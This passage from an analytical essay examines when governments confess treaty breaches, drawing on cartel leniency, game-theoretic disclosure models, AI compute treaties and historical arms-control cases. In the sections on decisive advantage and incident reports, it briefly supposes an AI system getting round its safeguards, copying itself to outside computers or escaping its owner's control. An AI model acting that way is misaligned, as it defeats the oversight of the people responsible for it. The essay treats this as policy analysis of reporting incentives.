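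Larger fines made European firms more likely to be the first to confess, and applications for leniency declined as authorities lost the ability to find cartels on their own.

### One government, no accomplice

Even when a treaty has penalties, a government that breaks it usually has no accomplice who might confess first. Suppose that Alder has broken some other rule alone, with the same profit, fine and chance of detection as before. Silence is worth $2 million and confessing is worth nothing, so Alder keeps quiet. With no partner to fear, it would prefer immunity only if inspectors had more than a three-in-ten chance of catching it. A government that exceeds a limit and misreports the figure is normally in this position. A treaty body therefore needs far better inspectors to get a confession by offering immunity than a competition authority needs against a cartel whose members distrust each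 other.

Competition authorities also have legal power over the firms they investigate. They can search offices without the owner's consent. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol by giving notice, but a firm cannot escape a fine that way. Among international bodies, the European Union comes closest to having this kind of power, because its Court can fine governments.

A treaty body also cannot promise full protection to a government that confesses. It can waive its own penalty, but other governments may still close a border or impose a duty on the country's exports. The government is then in much the same position as a firm that escapes a fine but becomes the first target for damages claims. A competition authority can ask its legislature to cap those claims, but no legislature can limit how rival governments respond to a confession.

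Personal risk also tends to keep treaty officials quiet, whereas it can give cartel members a reason to confess. A sales manager who helps the authority may avoid prison. A minister whose country exceeds a treaty limit is very unlikely to go to prison for it, while an official who tells a foreign body about the excess without permission may be breaking the law on state secrets.

Even among cartels, the threat of prison does not always produce confessions. Australia received fewer leniency applications in the four years after it introduced jail terms in 2009, possibly because members of existing cartels had more reason to stick together. New Zealand reported a significant increase in applications after it made cartels a crime in 2021, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the penalty.

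### Where a treaty might find an accomplice

Some treaty violations involve several parties that could betray one another, most clearly when those parties are in the same country. When Chinese foam manufacturers used the banned chemical CFC-11, somebody had to make, sell and deliver it, and each business involved knew something about the others. A national regulator could offer immunity to the first that came forward and prosecute the rest. This would help a government that wanted to know what its industries were doing, but not a treaty body if the government already knew and preferred to hide it.

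A firm that fears its employees will report it has a reason to confess first, even if it has no partners who could expose it. In the United States, a whistleblower who exposes a cartel may now receive up to 30 per cent of the fine, according to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*. The Justice Department made its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026, after a bid-rigging case against an online auction platform for used vehicles. A treaty body could create a similar fear in a government, but it would need money for rewards and a country willing to protect the informant.

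Two ministries are a poorer substitute for cartel members. Each may know what the other is hiding, but they serve the same government, which bears any treaty penalty as a whole and can punish the ministry that discloses a shortfall. An independent regulator with a legal duty to report would be harder to silence.

Governments can also share a secret. Suppose that Norvia produces 30 tonnes too much solvent and ships the excess to Sudria, an invented neighbour with a limit on imports. Each has invoices that prove the other's breach. If the treaty cut off aid to violators but spared the first to report, the two governments would face much the same choice as Alder and Birch.

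Immunity would not work quite the same way between governments, because they deal with each other on many subjects at once. If Sudria depends on Norvia for gas or military protection, Norvia can punish a betrayal far more severely than the treaty can punish silence. Cartel members also threaten to boycott or retaliate against a partner that confesses, but a court can protect a firm in ways that nobody can protect Sudria. Immunity would therefore work best between governments that need the treaty's benefits more than they need each other. If governments behaved like European companies, the organiser of the scheme would probably not be the first to confess.

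Zhou's finding about raids suggests how inspectors could get more reports under such an arrangement. If they caught Norvia shipping solvent to Sudria, Norvia's other customers might expect to be caught next and report their own purchases. This would work only if the treaty still offered immunity to customers whose purchases the inspectors had not yet found.

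## What changes when the hidden activity could bring a decisive strategic advantage?

The violations described so far brought limited gains. Foam manufacturers saved money by using a banned chemical, and cartels earned extra profit until someone exposed them. A decisive strategic advantage would be a far larger gain, a lead so great that rivals could no longer stop or punish the country that held it. Writers on AI use the term for what a country might gain by being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as the best humans at most mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass the best humans.

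Suppose that Norvia and its rivals have signed a treaty limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and that Norvia has secretly exceeded the limit. If it confesses, it gets help worth 2 and pays no penalty, so A is 2 and s is 0. Its choice still depends on the disclosure condition:

A − s − L ≥ (1 − p)G − pS.

L is the harm from what a confession reveals to rivals, G is the gain from continuing in secret, p is the chance that others find the violation, and S is the penalty if they do. The values below are invented.

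### A much larger gain

In the solvent example, G was 1, and help worth 2 was enough to bring an honest report. Suppose instead that G is 100 and S is 5, with L left at zero for now. If the chance of detection is even, hiding is worth 47.5 on average and disclosing is worth 2. Norvia would do better to disclose only if the chance of detection were above 93 per cent.

With a 50 per cent chance of detection, help would have to be worth 47.5, almost half the value of the prize, for Norvia to confess. A heavier penalty achieves more. With S at 50, Norvia confesses once the chance of detection reaches about 65 per cent, but a penalty that large goes far beyond anything in the climate or ozone treaties.

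### Detection has to come in time

The condition assumes that Norvia loses G and pays S whenever others find the violation. If Norvia completes its system first and the system gives it a decisive advantage, nobody can take the gain away or collect the penalty. In that case, only detection before completion counts towards p.

Suppose that S is 50 and that inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of uncovering the project eventually, but only a 40 per cent chance of doing so before it is complete. If late detection counted too, hiding would be worth −35 and Norvia would confess. Since only early detection counts, hiding is worth 40 and Norvia keeps quiet. Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, makes the same point in *Proving the Negative* about treaties that limit training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. If monitors detect a forbidden run only after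 its developers have trained and copied the model, he writes, they have "information, not a warning".

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why the prospect of future dealings cannot fill this gap. In the tariff model described earlier, an injured country punishes a cheat by withdrawing its cooperation for a while. Fearon instead imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, neither can rely on being able to retaliate, because the first betrayal would kill him.

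Fearon doubted that real leaders often face such a stark choice. Even in July 1914, when European governments held extreme views about the benefits of striking first, he found no leaders who reasoned that one side would attack whatever the peace terms. He thought the advantage of striking first more often makes a bargain difficult than impossible. If AI could give a decisive advantage at all, the situation would be closer to the gunslingers' case than anything in 1914 was.

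### Why promises fail when power is about to shift

Norvia might hope to avoid trouble by revealing its project and promising not to use it against anyone. Fearon also showed why its rivals would have little reason to believe that promise, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out a general condition under which such promises fail.

Suppose Norvia and its neighbour Sudria are dividing territory worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 from a war. Once Norvia's AI system is ready, Norvia's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent. It could then expect 72 from a war and would demand at least that much to keep the peace, leaving Sudria at most 28. Sudria therefore does better by attacking now, when it can expect 40.

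Both countries would prefer a lasting settlement that gave Norvia 55 and Sudria 45. But nothing would keep Norvia to 55 once it could get 72, and Sudria can foresee this. Powell shows that, in general, a bargain breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In this example, Norvia's expected payoff from war rises by 32, while peace saves only 20. If Norvia's chance of winning rose only to 60 per cent, its payoff would rise by 8 and Sudria would prefer peace.

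Neither country misunderstands the other or wants war for its own sake. Fearon adds that the declining country attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, not necessarily because it expects an invasion. The one way out he sees is for the rising country to give away some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals take territory to balance their own gains. For Norvia that would mean stopping the project or sharing the results, so a disclosure that reassured Sudria would also deprive Norvia of most of what it hoped to win.

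The same logic applies to promises made to Norvia. If it dismantles the project in return for several years of help, it gives up its bargaining power first and then depends on its rivals' goodwill to receive that help. It may reasonably value the help at less than the amount promised.

Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises an argument by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro that if everyone could see a military investment, others would deter it before it shifted the balance of power. A government set on such a shift therefore keeps its work secret or ambiguous, so a treaty that depends on self-reporting depends on the government with the most reason to stay silent.

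### What a confession tells rivals

When Norvia admitted using too much solvent, its rivals learned almost nothing they could use. They might learn more from an admission about AI, such as how far Norvia's researchers had got, how much computing power it could assemble and which methods had worked. Fearon describes a similar problem for Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders underestimated the Japanese army, and might have offered better terms if they had known its strength. But if the Japanese had explained how they planned to win, they would have made victory less likely.

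A rival could use what it learned from an honest report to catch up or to attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to doubt that a government would go to war over another's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if a rival's systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. An honest report from the leading project could supply that evidence.

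Now set L at 10, so that disclosing is worth −8. The table keeps A at 2, s at 0 and G at 100.

| Penalty if caught (S) | Chance of detection in time (p) | Value of disclosing | Value of hiding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | −8 | 47.5 | Hide |
| 5 | 1 | −8 | −5 | Hide |
| 50 | 0.5 | −8 | 25 | Hide |
| 50 | 0.8 | −8 | −20 | Disclose |

With a penalty of 5, Norvia is better off not disclosing, however likely detection is, because confessing would leave it worse off than certain exposure. With a penalty of 50, it is better off disclosing once the chance of detection reaches 72 per cent. These results assume that inspectors who catch Norvia learn less than it would have told them. If exposure revealed as much as a confession, the smaller penalty could also make disclosure the better choice, but only if the chance of detection reached about 94 per cent.

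Under a treaty without penalties, a country can never lose by hiding. Norvia therefore stays silent whenever disclosure would harm it more than the offered help would benefit it, even if it would gain little from the hidden activity and is certain to be detected.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a theory of arms control around the risk that inspections expose a country to attack. In their model, a country watching its rival must see enough to catch cheating, or the rival will arm in secret, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. For example, if a deal needs a 70 per cent chance of catching a secret project, but any inspection likely to catch more than half of such projects would also show the inspectors how to attack the country's defences, no level of inspection suits both sides.

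Their most surprising result is that without this conflict between transparency and security, a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Similarly, in the disclosure condition, if timely detection is certain, p equals 1 and G drops out, leaving only the help, the penalties and the harm from disclosure. A huge prize therefore rules out honesty only when nobody can detect the work in time, or when the monitoring needed to detect it would expose too much else.

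Coe and Vaynman found the conflict in negotiations over Iraq's weapons and in those held between the world wars and during the Cold War. They expect it to be worst where forbidden work is small, quick and easily mistaken for something legal, and where it shares a site with other secrets. AI training fits part of that description. The large buildings full of chips that it needs are hard to hide, but Daley points out that the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Even a series of usage figures could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. A rival could also store the figures and learn more from them later with better AI, so a government deciding what to report has to guess what its figures might eventually reveal.

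### If neither side expects a monopoly

Norvia's choice depends heavily on how likely it thinks its lead is to be decisive. If it sees only a 5 per cent chance, and otherwise expects no gain, G falls from 100 to 5. Suppose it can also make a report that reveals little, so L is 1. With S at 5 and an even chance of detection, disclosing is worth 1 and hiding is worth 0, so Norvia discloses.

This result requires both changes. If G were 5 but L stayed at 10, Norvia would hide its project even if detection were certain. If L were 1 but G stayed at 100, it would confess only if the chance of detection were above 94 per cent. The result is also fragile, because with the other terms unchanged, Norvia goes back to hiding once it sees more than a 7 per cent chance that its lead will be decisive. A penalty of 50 would raise that limit to 52 per cent.

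Daley reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. They would be declaring permitted work, which is easier than admitting a breach. He thinks the exchange could appeal to both if they expect AI development to continue, if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if the burden of an emergency effort to catch up outweighs the benefits of concealment. A country that expects a lasting, decisive lead has no reason to join, because warning its rival would weaken that lead, though a country that expects to fall behind would welcome the agreement.

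Daley adds that verification cannot create a shared interest where none exists. He assumes that interest to study monitoring problems, so his article doesn't show that Washington and Beijing have it now. The two governments may also judge their positions differently, since AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles. An agreement might be easiest to reach when each side suspects it could fall behind.

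### Could AI give a decisive advantage?

The main argument that hidden AI work could bring a decisive advantage starts from the fact that AI systems already help to build better ones. If each generation greatly speeds up work on the next, a small lead might grow quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of this view, including one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also raises the possibility that a small American lead would compound into a much larger one. Better AI could then be turned into military power through new weapons, faster industrial growth or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's forces. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence could give the first country to build it a weapon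 that overwhelms any enemy system.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle to a decisive advantage, because a country that attacks a nuclear power has to expect retaliation, however good its other forces are. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to contrast nuclear deterrence with a race to AGI. Suppose that a nuclear first strike costs 10 to mount, and that if it fails, retaliation costs the attacker 100. A strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 120. With a one-in-ten chance, the prize must be worth more than 1,000. The AGI race in the model has no equivalent of retaliation, because whoever comes second is completely dominated, so holding back no longer protects anyone. This conclusion assumes that AGI brings such domination, which is the point in dispute.

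Fearon rejects that premise in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that AGI could cancel nuclear deterrence only by enabling either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. This would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together, so even a brilliant system could not reliably estimate the chance of success. A threatened country could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or move its submarines into inland lakes. It could also smuggle bombs past a perfect missile shield. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2 per cent of China's population, yet its nuclear weapons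 make it quite secure against invasion.

Fearon's argument is persuasive about taking territory from a country with a well-protected nuclear force. It is much less reassuring for countries without one, and he accepts that early users of AGI might gain ground against them. He also allows that near-universal mind control would change his conclusion, though he doubts it is useful to plan for. Rendall and colleagues object to his scepticism about superintelligence in general. They reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and that people speculating about what superintelligence could do to their defences may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

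The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that the race to AGI looks bad whether or not AGI undermines nuclear deterrence. If deterrence stays intact, the winner will not rule the world, and if AGI undermines it, everyone is in danger, whoever wins.

A lead might also be too small or too brief to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that very advanced AI might dominate today's systems without dominating systems only slightly behind it. A country would then need a wide lead, which rivals could keep narrowing by stealing models or training their own on a leading model's answers. The paper places AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop the most capable state attackers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial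 Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. That is a short lead by historical standards, but it would matter if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months could be decisive.

The risk of theft lowers G, because a lead gives less advantage once it is copied, but it also raises L, because a government that fears theft has more reason not to describe its work.

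Rivals could also act before the leader finishes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect countries that are falling behind to consider sabotage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. In the disclosure condition, such an attack is a form of S that rivals can impose in time, and it could be much heavier than a treaty penalty. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, warns in the Perry World House collection that competition could lead states to assume the worst about each other's progress and strike on incomplete information. In that case, staying silent is dangerous, and a government whose work was less advanced than its rivals feared would gain by showing them how far it had got.

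The last reply is that a powerful AI system might escape its owner's control. Suppose Norvia expects to gain 100 if its system obeys and to lose 400 if it does not. If Norvia puts the chance of disobedience at one in five, its expected gain from finishing the system is zero. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve one another, would make a decisive lead more likely but would also leave less time to make the systems safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that some of the conditions for winning also make losing control more likely.

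A country can still have an incentive to continue a project that endangers it. If Norvia expects a rival to build an equally dangerous system anyway, stopping its own project protects it less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with payoffs that only rank the outcomes. In the usual model of a race, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races, so it should race whatever its rival does. To account for the dangers of racing and doubts about a decisive advantage, they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and the payoff when both race to 1. A country then gains nothing by racing if it trusts its rival to hold back, but it would still race if it expected its rival to race. Reliable information about the other side's conduct is therefore worth more when the danger is shared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying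 International Agreements on AI* that extreme shared risks have led rivals to cooperate before, though states may still refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot check that others are doing the same.

These replies give reasons to think a decisive advantage less likely, and the nuclear argument in particular is hard to dismiss, but they do not show that it is so unlikely that a government would ignore it. In the example above, Norvia stopped disclosing once it put the chance at more than 7 per cent, and few of the sceptics claim to know that the chance is lower than that. Belief in a decisive advantage can also do damage even if it is wrong. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) says that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives the race. It recommends that the United States make itself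 harder to hurt instead of trying to win. If other countries did the same, each would expect less from a secret lead, and G would fall for all of them.

### Incident reports and breach reports

A country that reports an incident, like one that reports a disease outbreak, admits no wrongdoing, whereas a country that reports a breach admits that it broke the agreement. Suppose one of Norvia's permitted AI systems gets round its safeguards and copies itself to outside computers. Norvia has broken no rule and gains little by keeping quiet, so let G be 0.5. Other countries may know how to contain the system, which makes their help worth 2, and Norvia loses 1 from what a careful report reveals. Disclosing is therefore worth 1 and hiding at most 0.5, so Norvia reports the incident even with no penalties and no chance that anyone else would find out.

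A country and its rivals both have reason to want a report when its AI might escape human control or spread to smaller states and terrorists. Brundage argues that neither the United States nor China would benefit if the other's AI escaped human control, and that both want to keep the most capable systems from smaller states and terrorists. Fearon thinks the greater danger from AGI is that it will help small groups build terrible weapons, and also sees a common interest in preventing this. Countries have no such shared interest in reporting a secret project that breaches the treaty, because the reporting country gives up an advantage and its rivals gain by learning of it.

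States' interests in incident reports only partly overlap. Explaining how somebody tricked a system into misbehaving can teach an enemy to do it again, and describing an escape may reveal how capable the system was. If such details raised Norvia's loss from reporting an incident from 1 to 3, it would keep the incident to itself. The treaty body would need to ask for what others need to protect themselves and as little else as possible.

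An incident can also expose a breach. If a system escapes from a project that exceeds the treaty's limit, Norvia cannot explain what happened without admitting that the project exists. If the fault is minor, G and L are large again, and Norvia will probably not report it. The projects furthest beyond the rules would then be the least likely to warn anyone about early signs of trouble.

A serious escape could change that calculation. Suppose that Norvia has lost control of the system and has nothing left to gain from secrecy, so G is zero. Norvia would gain 15 from other countries' help in containing the system, but would still lose 10 from what the admission reveals. If nobody else is likely to trace the system to Norvia, the country will confess as long as the penalty for doing so is no more than 5. A heavier penalty would keep it quiet when other countries most needed to know. A promise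 to waive the penalty in such an emergency would remove that obstacle, but it would also make starting a secret project slightly less risky.

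## When have states admitted to secret weapons work?

The closest real-world evidence on whether governments confess when the stakes are high comes from arms control. Some governments have admitted to secret or forbidden weapons work, while others have hidden it. Those that confessed may have expected mild treatment, or they may have had little left to protect because the work was over or others were about to find it.

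### Late launchers and secret germs

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements, one of which froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. The Soviet Union could have more than 740 launchers on submarines only if it scrapped older launchers. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, worked out the details. Once a new submarine began sea trials, the Soviets had four months to finish dismantling the launchers it replaced.

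The Soviet Union should have dismantled 51 launchers by about 1 March 1976 but had finished only eight, according to the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976). The United States had noticed and decided to complain, but Soviet officials acknowledged the delay first and promised to finish by 1 June, according to a State Department report printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The United States imposed no penalty, though the Soviets accepted its demand to start no more sea trials of missile submarines until they had caught up.

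The Soviets gave up very little by admitting this. American satellites were watching the sites, and the launchers were for old missiles that the Soviet Union was replacing anyway. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner at the time, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that this was the only clear violation he knew of, and that he did not believe the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than allowed.

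The Soviets were less reliable in reporting the dismantling of the launchers. On 1 June they announced that all 51 had been dismantled as agreed. In late September they claimed 61. By October the number due had risen to 67, but the CIA could confirm only 39, with another 20 nearly finished. The State Department later called such discrepancies minor, because nobody could have fired a missile from the launchers.

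The Soviets gave a better sign of candour in 1975, when they reported 23 submarine launchers above the 740 mark. American intelligence had expected them to report six, but analysts checked and found that the Soviet figure was right. The report gave Washington new information, but it was not an admission of a breach, since the Soviets had already begun to dismantle 34 older launchers.

It probably helped that the commission's rules kept its proceedings secret unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Graybeal thought this allowed the two sides to clear up ambiguous cases without outsiders concluding that the agreements were failing. The secrecy also spared them some of the embarrassment that remains even without formal penalties.

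In the same years, the Soviet government was secretly developing biological weapons on a huge scale. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans them but provides no inspectors. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failure to detect the programme to the lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting. Defectors exposed the programme, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, who fled to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, acknowledged it in 1992.

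In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added past weapons programmes. Nobody verifies the declarations or penalises a government for leaving something out, and for most of their history fewer than half of the members have filed them. The Soviet Union filed from 1987 but did not admit to the weapons programme it was then running, even though doing so carried no formal penalty. Russia admitted to a past programme in its 1992 declaration, but by then Western governments had known of it for three years.

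Neither SALT I nor the convention had fixed penalties, so they differed little in how they treated an admission and much more in what outsiders could see. Daley contrasts missile silos, which are large and stay in one place, with a fermenter that may be making beer, vaccines or biological agents. He places the computing clusters used for advanced AI somewhere between the two. The Soviets also had more to lose by admitting to the germ programme, which they wanted to continue, than by admitting that they were slow to scrap old launchers.

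### South Africa's twenty months of silence

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built and then dismantled six nuclear bombs. Soon after he took office in 1989, the government had decided to end the programme, and it finished dismantling the bombs shortly before South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 10 July 1991. The treaty bans members from making nuclear weapons after they join, so South Africa had not broken it. De Klerk (1993) pointed out in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* that the treaty did not require him to reveal the past programme.

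South Africa had been a member for twenty months by then. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee in charge of the dismantling, says the government considered an announcement when it joined but decided against it. The Wilson Center's *South Africa's Nuclear Deterrent Programme and Non-Proliferation Policy* (1993), presented at a workshop in Zimbabwe a few days after the speech, gives one reason. The IAEA was then preoccupied with Iraq's secret programme, and South Africa did not want "possible adverse treatment as a result". This is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that a government delayed an honest report because it feared punishment.

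The same account also mentions the country's political transition as a reason. The Mail & Guardian adds that de Klerk waited until after a whites-only referendum on his reforms in March 1992, because he did not want to antagonise conservative voters.

South Africa had no obvious reason to expect milder treatment in 1993 than before, but suspicion about its weapons programme had grown. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a brief written the day after de Klerk's speech, judged that press reports and scrutiny at home and abroad "probably forced de Klerk's hand". According to South African History Online, the government had at first hoped never to admit that the programme existed. De Klerk complained that allegations of a hidden uranium stockpile were hurting the country's nuclear industry.

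South Africa had also received its main rewards before de Klerk's confession, which protected those gains more than it added to them. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions after South Africa joined the treaty, and South Africa returned to the IAEA's general conference in September 1991 after twelve years away.

*Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) describes the inspections that followed in South Africa as cooperative visits by a few people. Kelley took part in them, as well as in inspections in Iraq and Libya. South Africa even kept the highly enriched uranium from which it had made the bombs. Inspectors could check the uranium against production records, and by September 1993 the IAEA had found the declared amount consistent with what the plant could have made. The history of the bombs was harder to confirm because South Africa had destroyed most of the hardware and documents.

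De Klerk said in the speech that his government was "concealing nothing", but he did not mention Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological weapons programme that the armed forces were still winding down. Most of its details became public in 1998 through hearings of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. He had told the truth about the nuclear programme, but it had already ended and many outsiders already suspected it.

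### Samples in Seoul

South Korea made its admissions in 2004, after years of questions. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) traces them to November 1997, when samples from a research reactor site in Seoul turned out to contain two particles with traces of plutonium. When the agency raised this in 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge separating any plutonium, which is a step towards making a bomb. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the agency asked for an explanation that December. In March 2004 South Korea admitted that scientists had separated plutonium in an experiment in 1982.

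South Korea had also twice refused to let inspectors visit a laser laboratory in Daejeon, in December 2002 and April 2003. In February 2004 a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, came into force and required it to declare more of its nuclear activities. The government let inspectors into the laboratory in March but did not allow them to take samples, and it maintained that the laser work had involved no nuclear material. In August it declared that scientists there had enriched uranium in 2000. They had made only 200 milligrams, but had enriched some of it to 77 per cent, close to the level of about 80 per cent used in South Africa's first armed device.

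Even then, South Korea's declaration was incomplete. Inspectors uncovered some of the work on making uranium metal, and in October South Korea disclosed another enrichment experiment after the IAEA asked about it based on published information.

The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. A report on the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* page supports this for the laser work. The scientists' institute told its ministry only in late June 2004, and seems to have thought it could hide such small experiments. If that account is right, the government reported the experiments within about two months of learning of them. But it had earlier turned inspectors away without finding out what the laboratory had done.

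South Korea's experiments were all over by 2004. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but noted the small quantities involved and welcomed the country's corrective actions (IAEA 2004). It did not refer the case to the Security Council. The Japan Times (2004) described the criticism as relatively mild and the government as embarrassed.

Critics saw South Korea's mild treatment as favouritism. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argued that South Korea had admitted to the same kinds of violation as Iran, which the agency continued to investigate. The cases differed in that an exile group had exposed Iran's programme in 2002 and Iran was still building a large enrichment plant, whereas South Korea's equipment was small and already dismantled. South Korea was also an American ally. Down To Earth's *US, IAEA flayed for double standards* (1993) reported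 similar complaints after de Klerk's speech. If governments believe that mild treatment depends on having the right allies, South Korea's example will not reassure those without such allies.

### Libya gives up a failing programme

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It had bought equipment for enriching uranium from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network but was far from having a bomb. Western intelligence agencies knew a lot about these dealings, and in October 2003 they had stopped a ship carrying parts to Libya.

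Kelley says that Libya gave up a failing programme after watching the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The invasion cannot be the whole explanation, because Libyan and American officials had been holding secret talks about ending sanctions since 1999. Libya gained a lot from the agreement, as the United States soon lifted most of its sanctions. Libya also surprised Western agencies by disclosing that it had drawings and instructions for building a nuclear explosive.

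*Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* (Kerr, 2019) notes that the IAEA verified the end of Libya's nuclear programme. Libya's chemical declaration was less honest. After rebels backed by NATO aircraft overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities declared chemical weapons that he had kept back. North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their own nuclear weapons. A government deciding whether to confess has to consider how rivals will treat it years after it gives up the weapons.

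### Declarations with gaps

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and kept sanctions in place until it complied. Iraq declared part of its chemical arsenal but denied having biological weapons. It also hid its main method of enriching uranium until inspectors caught trucks moving the equipment that June. In July 1995, it admitted to an offensive biological programme. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan that August, and Iraq then acknowledged that it had put germs and toxins into weapons.

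Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its arsenal in 1991, so it was hiding past weapons work that it could no longer use. Saddam later told an American interrogator that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about the consequences of keeping inspectors out. In the disclosure condition, this means that L, the harm from what a confession reveals to rivals, was large. Iraq also had little reason to expect a reward for confessing, because American officials had said they wanted sanctions to stay while Saddam was in power.

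By 2003 Iraq was cooperating extensively and inspectors could document that it had no nuclear programme left, but the United States still invaded. Two of Kelley's lessons are that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it, and that others may refuse to accept even a successful disarmament. Iraq's earlier lies and unsupervised destruction of weapons had made its later honesty hard to believe.

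In its first nuclear declaration, in May 1992, North Korea admitted that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. IAEA chemists examined samples from the site and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. The agency then demanded access to two undeclared sites, using a right to "special inspections" that Kelley says it has hardly ever exercised. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its departure that June and accepted a freeze on its plutonium production in 1994, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, but it never corrected the declaration.

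Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Inspectors found gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it many times over the following years. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017. In 2021 the convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, its successors promised to help account for whatever remained.

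Each of these governments admitted part of the truth and withheld the rest. Kaplow and Shavell had this behaviour in mind when they advised inspectors to keep checking parties that confess to something small. North Korea seems to have been trying to satisfy the inspectors with a small admission when it declared 90 grams, but this failed because the samples contained more information than it seems to have expected.

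### Mild treatment or nothing left to hide?

| Case | What the state hid or failed to do | When it admitted this | Chance of detection by then | Was the work over? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet launchers | Missed a deadline for scrapping old launchers | April 1976 | Already detected | Launchers were obsolete | New deadline, no penalty |
| South Africa | Six nuclear bombs | March 1993 | Strong suspicion | Yes | Friendly inspections |
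| Libya | Enrichment equipment and bomb drawings | December 2003 | Partly detected | No, but it was failing | Most US sanctions lifted |
| South Korea | Plutonium and enrichment experiments | March to October 2004 | Plutonium detected, inspectors gaining access | Yes | Mild criticism |
| Soviet biological weapons | A large weapons programme | 1992, by Russia | Defectors had exposed it | No, until 1992 at the earliest | No formal penalty |
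| Iraq | Enrichment and biological weapons | In stages, 1991 to 1995 | Inspectors and a defector exposed much of it | Largely, after 1991 | Continued sanctions |
| North Korea | Most of its plutonium work | Never corrected its 1992 declaration | Samples exposed the gap | No | Threat to leave the NPT, then an aid deal |
| Syria | Part of its chemical weapons work | Piecemeal, from 2014 | Inspectors found gaps | No | Suspended rights |

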